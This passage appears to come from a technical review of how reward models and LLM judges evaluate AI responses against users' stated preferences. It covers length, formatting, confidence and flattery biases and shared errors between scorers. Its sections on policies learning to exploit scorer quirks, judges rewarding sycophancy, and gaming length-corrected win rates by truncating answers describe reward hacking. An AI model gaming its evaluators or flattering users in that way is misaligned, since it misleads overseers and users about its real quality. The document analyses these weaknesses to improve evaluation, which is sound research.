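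Neither ArmoRM nor GPT-4o appears in these results or in those of Pitis and colleagues. A swap test for the Amulet experiments would take little compute, because Amulet has already produced both a "concise" and a "verbose" answer to each question. ArmoRM and GPT-4o would only need to compare those two answers under each preference. For the 548 Personal questions, that would take about 2,200 ArmoRM scores per model.

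### When the scorer has to guess the preference

A scorer can also go wrong because it doesn't know what the user wants. Pitis and colleagues separate this problem from poor judgment with an upper bound on the scorer's error:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is the true difference in usefulness between two responses, and Δ̂ is the scorer's estimate of it. The user's actual preference is c, and the scorer's estimate of it is ĉ. The first term on the right is the error the scorer would make if it were given c. The second is the change in Δ̂ from using ĉ instead of c.

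In the battery example from the first section, the short answer's true lead was 0.8 for a user who wanted concision. Suppose a scorer given this preference estimates the lead at 0.5, an error of 0.3. Without the preference, it might score the answers as if the user wanted detail and estimate −0.6 instead. That changes the estimate by |0.5 − (−0.6)| = 1.1, so the total error can be at most 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4. Here it is exactly 1.4 because both errors favour the long guide.

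(The paper also gives a version for cases where several preferences are possible. It weights the errors in judgment by how likely each preference is, and the errors in guessing by how strongly the scorer favours one response under each preference.)

A stated preference should make the second term small, since it leaves little to guess. But if a scorer ignores "be concise" and still estimates −0.6, the whole error of 1.4 moves into the first term. Researchers can detect this only if they give the scorer the preference. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a scorer that ignores preferences from one that would use them.

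### Personalized RewardBench and the missing profile

Whether the scorer reads the preference matters for the results in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). Ma, Gao and colleagues report that the best current scorer reaches an accuracy of only 75.94%, and they conclude that reward models struggle with personal preferences.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The questions come from LaMP-QA, an earlier dataset that also lists the points each user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two responses to each question, with instructions to include those points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one.

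In one example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor, and the list includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an honest conversation and suggests how to approach it. The rejected response advises the student to change their research focus and largely leaves the supervisor out.

Five people rated the responses from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subjects.

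| | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The biggest difference by far is in coverage of the user's points, as Ma and colleagues intended. But by default, the scorers didn't receive the user's profile (their earlier posts) or the list of points. The 75.94% therefore measures how often a scorer with no information about the user happens to favour the response written for that user. That figure is for lifestyle questions only, and the same scorer got 75.51% on society and 72.36% on arts.

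Ma and colleagues say the figures without a profile are higher than the roughly 50% one might expect because many of the users' points are things most people would want, such as advice about talking to the supervisor when the question is about the supervisor. Another possible reason is that the rejected responses were rated 0.40 to 0.67 points less helpful on average, and somewhat less relevant and accurate. Those gaps are small compared with the gap in coverage, but a scorer could still pick many of the chosen responses on general quality alone.

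Ma and colleagues checked whether writing style reveals which response was chosen. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen response with 61% to 65% accuracy. They consider this too low to be a useful shortcut, but several of the reward models they tested scored in about the same range. The classifier, however, had the advantage of training on this data. Rewording all the responses changed the reward models' average accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is better evidence that style wasn't the main cue.

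The best scorer was Gemini-3-Flash, which also wrote both responses in every pair. An ordinary preference for its own writing therefore wouldn't explain this result, but it may be unusually good at spotting which of its own answers left out the obvious points.

When Gemini-3-Flash also received the list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This probably overstates how well other judges would do, since Gemini had used the same lists to write the responses. The gain is still consistent with the results on RPR, where scorers did much better with an explicit criterion than with a scenario. Pasting the user's earlier posts into the prompt made reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to turn those posts into a list of points usually restored or improved their accuracy.

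Researchers could turn the benchmark into a real swap test by giving the scorer the list of points twice, once as things the user wants and once as things the user wants to avoid, and checking whether it switches to the rejected response.

### Scorers designed to use preferences

Some recent scorers infer a user's preferences from the user's history, write them down, and then judge responses against them. The same approach could work for stated preferences.

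Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, present a reward model that writes out its reasoning. It receives the question, two responses, some of the user's earlier choices, and any preferences the user has stated. It then describes what this user probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response on them. Its training has three stages:

- It learns from example evaluations that OpenAI's o3 model wrote.
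- Reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the user's choice and for covering the user's known preferences.
- It practises on a growing share of difficult cases.

P-GenRM can also average several evaluations, including some that use the preferences of similar users. The table compares its 8-billion-parameter version with other scorers of the same size on two sets of real people's choices, one from Chatbot Arena and one from PRISM, a collection of individual feedback on chatbots.

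| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The Bradley–Terry model, which learned only what people in the dataset tend to like, achieves most of P-GenRM's large gain over the untrained judge. P-GenRM beats it by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM.

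Another of the paper's experiments is closer to a swap test. When P-GenRM used only the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This suggests that its judgments depend on whose preferences it is given.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave o3 various facts about PRISM users. Adding the user's own instructions for how the AI should behave raised its accuracy only from 62.4% to 64.2%. This small gain doesn't show that a judge is insensitive to such instructions. Their example of an instruction is that the AI should be kind, respectful and truthful, and in many pairs both responses probably were. The test also measured whether o3 predicted the user's choice, not whether the response complied with the instruction.

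Specific criteria seem to help judges much more than a general description of the user. In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) tested four judges, including GPT-4o, on the choices of 100 users. Given a user's history and a new question, the judges identified which of two checklists matched the user's preferences only 50–53% of the time, close to chance. When they were given the correct checklist and asked to choose between two responses, their accuracy rose to 81–87%, from 52–57% without it. A general description of the user raised it only to 66–69%. The judges were poor at inferring preferences from a user's history, but they applied them quite well once they were explicit.

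P-Check trains a small, three-billion-parameter model to write a checklist. It labels each item as essential, important or optional. A judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on every item, and the final score is a weighted sum.

To decide which items matter in the training data, Seo and Lee compare the response that the user chose with a set of other responses, including some written for users with very different tastes. They measure how much closer the others come to the chosen response when an item is removed:

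saliency = (others' score ÷ chosen response's score, without the item) − (the same ratio, with every item)

Suppose a user wants to compare two phones and likes short bullet points. The checklist has two items, "uses short bullet points" and "is accurate". The chosen response scores 9 and 8 on them, and the other responses average 3 and 7. With both items, the ratio of the others' total to the chosen response's total is 10/17, or 0.59. Without the bullet-point item, the ratio rises to 7/8, or 0.88, and the increase of 0.29 is that item's saliency. Without the accuracy item, it falls to 3/9, or 0.33, which gives a negative saliency that P-Check sets to zero. Accuracy still matters to the user, but it doesn't help distinguish what this user wants from what others want. The method gives weight to the part of the score that depends on the preference, which is what a scorer needs to pass a swap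 test.

With two small Llama models as judges, P-Check raised average accuracy across three benchmarks from 53.2% to 63.6%. (Seo and Lee describe this as a 19.61% improvement, which is relative to the starting accuracy. The gain is 10.4 percentage points.) The results for GPT-4o are more relevant to evaluations such as Amulet's:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with P-Check |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 58.9% | 64.8% |
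| Chatbot Arena | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| BESPOKE | 63.3% | 77.7% |

The checklist model was trained only on data from PRISM users, so the larger gains on the other two benchmarks are a good sign that the method carries over to new data.

When the user has already stated a preference, researchers don't need to infer it and can write the checklist themselves. For "be concise", they might check whether the response answers the question and whether any sentence could be cut without losing something the user needs. This works less well for preferences that are hard to put into rules. Seo and Lee say a checklist may only partly capture tone, style and pacing, and "be uplifting" depends on all three. A bad item also affects every score that uses it, so a checklist that equated "uplifting" with exclamation marks would consistently reward the wrong answers.

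## Length and style: biases that help or oppose the preference

When one answer keeps a general advantage in a swap test, surface features may be part of the reason. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and confident wording among the shortcuts that reward models learn. A shortcut is a feature that often goes with the preferred response in the training data but isn't the quality the score is meant to measure.

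A length or style bias can raise or lower a measure of preference-following, depending on what the user asked for. Suppose a method follows requests for verbose and concise answers equally well, and in both cases this alone should give it a lead of 0.5 over its opponent on the Bradley–Terry scale, or a 62% win rate. Suppose the judge also adds 0.4 to whichever answer is longer. When users ask for verbose answers, the method's answers are longer than its opponent's, so its lead grows to 0.9 and its win rate to 71%. When they ask for concise answers, its answers are shorter, so its lead shrinks to 0.1 and its win rate to 52%.

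With "be creative", the error could go either way, because a creative answer might be a long story or a one-line slogan.

Averaging the two leads gives 0.5 again, so testing a method on opposite preferences, as the Amulet experiments did, partly checks for length bias, as long as the length differences are about equal.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets and compared the scores of eight responses to the same prompt. The correlation between length and score was 0.72 for general questions, 0.67 for synthetic conversations and 0.55 for technical questions.

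The labels in the training data favored long answers much less than these correlations suggest. For the general questions, people preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs. The reward model seems to have exaggerated this slight tendency and scored responses mainly by length.

Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy to get high scores from that reward model. Its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the improvement in score remained. They also trained a policy using only a target length, with no reward model. It won 56% of judged comparisons with the original model, while the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%.

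Those reward models are now old, and newer ones don't all favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest of the five, based on a model called DeBERTa, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected by choosing training data that discouraged verbosity.

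The direction of a single reward model's length bias can depend on the questions used. Fein and colleagues describe a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as overcorrected, yet its scores still correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2. That correlation isn't necessarily a bias, since the better answers there may simply be longer. Still, researchers can't assume that a length bias found on one set of questions will have the same direction on another.

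Correcting for length bias can also reverse it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. Across all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But researchers compare responses to the same prompt, and among those, four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on general questions. For three of the four, this bias was stronger than any length bias they had started with. On maths problems, all five reward models tested ended up favouring longer answers. ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which also works on average over a dataset, could have similar side effects.

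### Lists and formatting

Chat models often use Markdown to format answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested scorers by having a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature and keep the rest roughly the same. The scorers preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and, in a similar test of length, the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

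*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether style can outweigh a factual error. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

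The table shows how often three of the models picked the right answer.

| Reward model | Right answer has the fuller style | Same style | Wrong answer has the fuller style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| FsfairX, the source of ArmoRM's backbone | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The first two models choose the right answer less than half the time when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. SOLAR has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, toward plainer answers. These results are from 2024, and average scores on RM-Bench have risen since, but an average can rise without the gap between the columns closing.

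RM-Bench measures correctness, and its prompts don't ask for a style. Still, the last column resembles a comparison in which the user asks for plain answers, one method complies, and the other uses headings and bullet points anyway. The method that complies starts at a disadvantage with most of these scorers.

### Confident tone

When Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. The models often chose a wrong answer because it sounded sure, which goes beyond a reasonable preference for a direct correct answer over a hesitant correct one.

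All five reward models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant version of the same answer, although the hesitant version is better because it at least warns the reader. If a user asks a model to say how sure it is, these reward models therefore penalize it for expressing doubt, especially when the warning would be most useful.

### Flattery

A response can flatter users by praising them or by agreeing with something they got wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested responses that mixed the two, using questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it about as often as people did. Three judges, including GPT-4o, chose it about 75–85% of the time. If this holds for other questions, GPT-4o win rates for "be uplifting" may be more inflated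 than ArmoRM scores, because encouragement easily turns into praise.

Reward models do worse when the user is plainly wrong. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the reward models preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

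A judge may reward sycophancy even when told not to. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between responses using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### The expected error for each preference

The sign of the error depends on whether the scorer favours a feature and whether following the preference adds or removes it. In the table, the scorer is assumed to favour long, formatted, confident and flattering answers. "Too high" means that the scorer overrates responses that follow the preference relative to those that don't.

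| Stated preference | Length bias | Formatting bias | Confidence bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be verbose | Too high | Either | Either | Either |
| Be concise | Too low | Too low | Too high | Either |
| Be creative | Either | Too low | Either | Little effect |
| Be uplifting | Either | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Be formal | Either | Either | Either | Too low |
| Be sycophantic | Too high | Little effect | Either | Too high |
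| Write in plain paragraphs | Either | Too low | Little effect | Little effect |
| Say how sure you are | Too high | Little effect | Too low | Little effect |
| Be blunt | Too low | Either | Too high | Too low |

These entries are expected rather than measured. If a scorer has the opposite bias, as several newer reward models do on length, "too high" and "too low" swap in that column.

The row for "be concise" shows why the total error can be hard to predict. A short answer has less room for lists and detail, which lowers its score, but it also tends to drop phrases such as "it depends", which raises the score. The effect of flattery is unclear because praise takes extra words, while agreeing with someone can take fewer words than correcting them. Lamparth and colleagues looked at responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with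 the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Other features, such as jargon, could have columns too. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models and people chose different responses in more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon, mostly because the models favored jargon more than people did. That bias would help a method when the stated preference is "be complex" and hurt it when the preference is "explain it simply".

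Because the features are linked, removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither of these side effects happened without the length penalty, and a researcher who checked only length would have missed both.

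### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known length correction for judged win rates. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The corrected version estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers in each pair were equally long.

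It does this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms. With the baseline's own constants absorbed into the others, the formula is

P(model preferred) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ_x )

- θ is the model term, which covers how good the model's answers are in general.
- φ · tanh(d / s) is the length term. Here d is the model's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less once the gap is large.
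- ψ · γ_x is the instruction term. It allows for some instructions being harder than others, and for models differing in how much that matters.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

Length-controlled win rate = average over x of σ( θ + ψ · γ_x )

The result is easy to interpret as an ordinary win rate because a model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a 60% win rate into 40%.

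To test the correction, they told models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as possible. These are some of the results:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
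| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Adding one sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its controlled win rate by less than 10. With the correction, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models that wrote long ones fell. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people do the voting, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

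The correction can be exploited in a way that matters for concise answers. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute their losses to length and discount them. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the win rate to 12.2% but didn't fully remove the advantage.

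The correction is a clear improvement for measuring general quality. But it treats a request for concise or detailed answers as a way of gaming the benchmark, even though following preferences means satisfying that request.

### When the user asked for the length

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers want to compare answers as if they were the same length. Researchers don't want this when the user's instruction is "be concise", because a shorter answer is much of what the user asked for.

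In a test of "be concise", φ combines two effects. The judge may generally favor long answers, which is a bias. It may also favor short answers because the prompt requests them, as a good judge should. Setting the length term to zero removes both effects.

Here is an invented example for "be concise" and "be verbose". The method's answers are one standard deviation shorter or longer than the baseline's, as requested, so tanh(d / s) is −0.76 or +0.76. The model term θ is 0.1, and the instruction term is zero. The judge's general bias toward longer answers contributes 0.4 to φ. The request contributes −1.6 for "be concise" and +1.6 for "be verbose", so φ is −1.2 and 2.0 respectively.

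| | "Be concise" | "Be verbose" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 73% | 84% |
| Length term set to zero | 52% | 52% |
| Only the general liking for length removed | 79% | 79% |

The raw figures are off by about five points, in opposite directions. The standard correction brings both to 52%, which suggests that the method barely follows either preference. For "be concise", the correction lowers the win rate, although removing only the bias would have raised it.

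In practice, the correction might remove less than this. The regression can separate the length term from the model term only if the difference in length varies between questions. If a method's answers are always shorter by a similar amount, the regression can attribute part of the length effect to θ, and the penalty on large φ makes this more likely. The corrected figure then depends partly on how consistent the method's answer lengths are, which it isn't meant to measure.

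A better correction would estimate the general bias toward length from comparisons where the user stated no preference, and remove only that amount. Another way is to test opposite requests and average the results, which gives 0.4 for −1.2 and 2.0. Both approaches assume that the judge's bias stays the same when the request changes, which researchers would have to check.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead states the desired length in the prompt. It argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, so a judge has nothing to compare an answer's length with. It also reports that changing the length requested from one model moved that model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. So length control doesn't fully stop length from affecting the result, even though it can remove an effect that researchers want to keep.

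Formatting raises similar problems. Chatbot Arena's style control adjusts for Markdown as well as length. It would be unsuitable for a request such as "use bullet points" because it would discount the bullet points the user wanted.

Length control is more suitable for a preference such as "be formal", where a judge shouldn't reward length itself, but it can still overcorrect. "I would be grateful if you could reply" is more formal than "please reply" partly because of the additional words, and a regression doesn't separate those words from padding.

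### People like long answers too

A scorer may be right to favour these features, since people often like long, well-organised answers. In the training examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two responses had a structure such as a list, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models also favoured lists about as often as the people in their own study did. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because its developers found that people had similar biases.

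This argument is partly right as a defence of scores for general quality. It is most convincing for lists, where scorers and people largely agree. It is less convincing for length, because AlpacaEval matched human voters better after the length correction, which suggests that the judge had cared more about length than the voters did. It doesn't work for flattery, because people didn't share the judges' liking for it.

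But a feature that people value on average isn't necessarily one that this user wants. Suppose 80% of users would prefer the 200-word guide on car battery care and 20% would prefer the 19-word answer. A scorer that always chose the guide would be right for 80% of users. Most users who type "be concise" probably belong to the 20%, though, so the scorer would usually be wrong for them.

The distinction is harder to apply when the request doesn't mention the feature. Someone who asks for a creative story may also enjoy a longer one, so a scorer that rewards length could predict their satisfaction quite well. But it would still measure creativity poorly, because a dull story could win by being longer. Comparing stories of similar length would help show whether the scorer scores the more creative one higher.

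## Bias shared between the scorer and what it scores

The Amulet and T-POP papers both report a reward-model score and a judged win rate. When the two favour a method, the argument for it usually goes like this:

1. The reward-model score rose.
2. The judge chose the method's answers over the baseline's more than half the time.
3. The reward model and the judge make their mistakes independently.
4. So the method probably improved preference-following.

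The argument depends on the third premise, which is easy to leave unstated. If both scorers overrate flattery, a method that flatters the user will raise both scores without following the stated preference any better. Overrating flattery would then be a shared bias, meaning an error that a scorer has in common with another scorer, or with the data or model that shaped the policy.

### How much agreement is worth

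Suppose a reward model and a judge each pick the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comparisons and both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They therefore agree in 68% of comparisons, and counting only those cuts the error rate from 20% to 4/68, or about 5.9%.

Correlated errors reduce this benefit. If both scorers have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

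P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Both right | Scorers agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% | 84% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The scorers agree more often as their errors become more alike, so high agreement can be weak evidence that they are accurate. But two very accurate scorers would also agree often, so a researcher needs some way to distinguish accuracy from shared error.

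Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency that does this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both scorers are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the scorers' accuracies. In the middle row of the table, c_obs is 0.84 and c_exp is 0.68, so k is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. This equals the correlation, as it does whenever the two scorers have the same error rate. For choices between two answers, c_obs is the rate of agreement, which can be computed without human labels. The accuracies require human labels for at least a sample of the items.

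Averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't remove a bias that both scorers share. Suppose a method makes answers more ornate without improving preference-following, and both scorers add 0.4 to the scores of ornate answers on the Bradley–Terry scale. The method's answers will then win about 60% of comparisons under each scorer. With 548 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 64%, which excludes 50%, so both scorers would wrongly indicate that the method improves preference-following.

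### The same scorer for feedback and testing

In each round, T-POP writes two answers to a question, the user picks the better one, and a small neural network learns from the choice and steers later answers. In the experiments, GPT-4o stands in for the user for up to 100 rounds, then judges the final win rates using the same prompt template. If GPT-4o mistakes exclamation marks for an uplifting tone, T-POP can learn to add them, and the same mistake will raise its win rate.

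T-POP is meant to learn what a particular user likes, so when GPT-4o is both the user and the judge, the win rates are fair evidence that T-POP can learn GPT-4o's choices. They are weaker evidence that T-POP's answers are more uplifting to people, or that it beats Amulet and plain prompting, which had no chance to learn from the judge.

The comparison of three judges by Qu and colleagues, described earlier, partly tests this. If T-POP had mainly learned GPT-4o's quirks, its lead over Amulet should have shrunk with the other two judges. The lead was 0.1 points with GPT-4o, 0.6 with DeepSeek and −0.3 with Qwen, so it did not consistently shrink. But with GPT-4o, both methods won about 97% of comparisons against the unmodified model, so T-POP had almost no lead that could shrink.

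The test also used only one model, one dataset and one preference, "concise", which leaves judges less room to disagree than "uplifting" or "creative" would. Qu and colleagues say T-POP averaged 95.5% "across all independent evaluators", but that average includes GPT-4o. Without GPT-4o, T-POP and Amulet both average about 94.5%.

Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-4o's feedback explains less of T-POP's success than one might expect. They reversed a random share of GPT-4o's choices and measured the result with ArmoRM:

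| Share of choices reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| No training on choices | 0.451 |

When half the choices are reversed at random, they carry essentially no information about which answer GPT-4o preferred, yet 78% of the score gain remained (0.159 of 0.205). Qu and colleagues interpret these results as robustness to moderate noise, but most of the gain in this test seems to come from something other than learning the user's preference, and the paper doesn't identify what. T-POP is therefore less likely to have raised its ArmoRM score by copying GPT-4o's biases, but the score is also harder to interpret as a measure of personalisation.

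The same reward model can also both choose the preferred answers for training and score the trained models. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proposes training methods for cases where users' preferences differ from those in the training data. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a weighted mix of two objectives from the reward model ArmoRM determined which was better. Sahu and Wells then scored the trained models on five ArmoRM outputs, three of which they hadn't used in training: honesty, coherence and one labelled "ArmoRM". Their methods did better than standard methods on these three.

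Holding out objectives is better than testing only on the ones used in training, but it doesn't make the scorer independent. All 19 ArmoRM ratings are weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, and most correlate strongly with verbosity. A policy that learns to be wordy because this raises its helpfulness score could also raise its honesty score without becoming more honest. If the output labelled "ArmoRM" is the overall score, it also includes the objectives used in training.

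Sahu and Wells also ran a test that depends less on ArmoRM. They trained models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, then tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of response pairs with human preferences. For the smaller of two Llama models, training made the human-preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one in 77.3% of pairs with their best method and 72.1% with a standard one.

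Sahu and Wells chose not to train on HH-RLHF, to avoid "target leakage". But they labeled their training pairs with ArmoRM's gated score, and Wang and colleagues list 157,000 HH-RLHF pairs among the gate's training data. The effect is probably small, since the gate only sets the weights on the objectives. It also can't easily explain why one method beat another, because both learned from the same labels. Still, it is hard to be sure that a test is independent without checking the training data of every model involved.

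### A judge related to the author of the training data

A judge doesn't need to give feedback directly to influence the policy it later scores. Many developers train small models on text that a larger model wrote, and the larger model, or a relative of it, may then serve as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether this gives the small model an unfair advantage. They distinguish three relationships between the author of the training data and the judge:

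- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, so each large model had one "student" of each type. They used versions without instruction training to limit the influence of other models' answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

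The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both students' teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than that. Li and colleagues calculate this percentage increase for both students and take the mean.

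| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The first row shows a very large effect. If the two students were evenly matched on average, changing the judge would change the winner.

The last row is harder to interpret because the score measures how much the two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, disagree. It would be close to zero if neither was biased, but also if both favoured the same style. A judge from another company may therefore give the same verdicts without being any more neutral.

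Li and colleagues then varied the relationship for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the judge was connected to the student | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series by the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
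| The judge only chose between pairs of training answers | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The second row shows that the bias can remain almost as strong after an extra generation of training. The fifth row is the most relevant to reward models and simulated users, which usually choose between answers rather than write them. Training on the judge's choices seems to transfer much less of its style than training on its text, though longer or more intensive training on those choices might transfer more.

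The bias also grew with the share of training text that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. It was strongest in the smallest student models, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because small models mostly pick up features that recur often, such as format.

When asked to identify a related student's answers, the judges mostly did no better than chance, so they weren't simply recognising their students. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing, so each student had picked up distinctive features.

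To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. In the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini students, neutralising style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising format cut it to 9.8%. This suggests that much of the bias comes from presentation. That is worrying for tests of stated preferences, because many of those preferences are about presentation.

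These experiments don't establish which student was better. Li and colleagues address this with human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model at a rate 17.8 points higher than it wrongly chose the other one. Changing the prompt didn't help (18.3 points), and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly (15.6). Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers left it at 18.7, so paraphrasing isn't a reliable fix, despite the earlier result.

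### Two scorers with a common ancestor

ArmoRM may share biases with GPT-4o, although Qu and colleagues describe it as an independent and unbiased check because the two share "no architectural lineage". A reward model gets most of its standards from its labels, and ArmoRM's instruction-following objective was trained almost entirely on GPT-4's ratings. If GPT-4 tended to overrate elaborate wording and GPT-4o inherited that tendency, both scorers would reward such wording.

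Nobody seems to have measured how closely ArmoRM's errors match GPT-4o's. The leakage results suggest that the connection could be modest, because the bias was much weaker between members of a model family than within a single model, and weaker still between members from different series. The errors aren't identical, since the two scorers disagreed about Amulet's "verbose" answers from Qwen2-7B. They are probably partly correlated, so ArmoRM adds some evidence to a GPT-4o win rate, but less than an independent scorer would.

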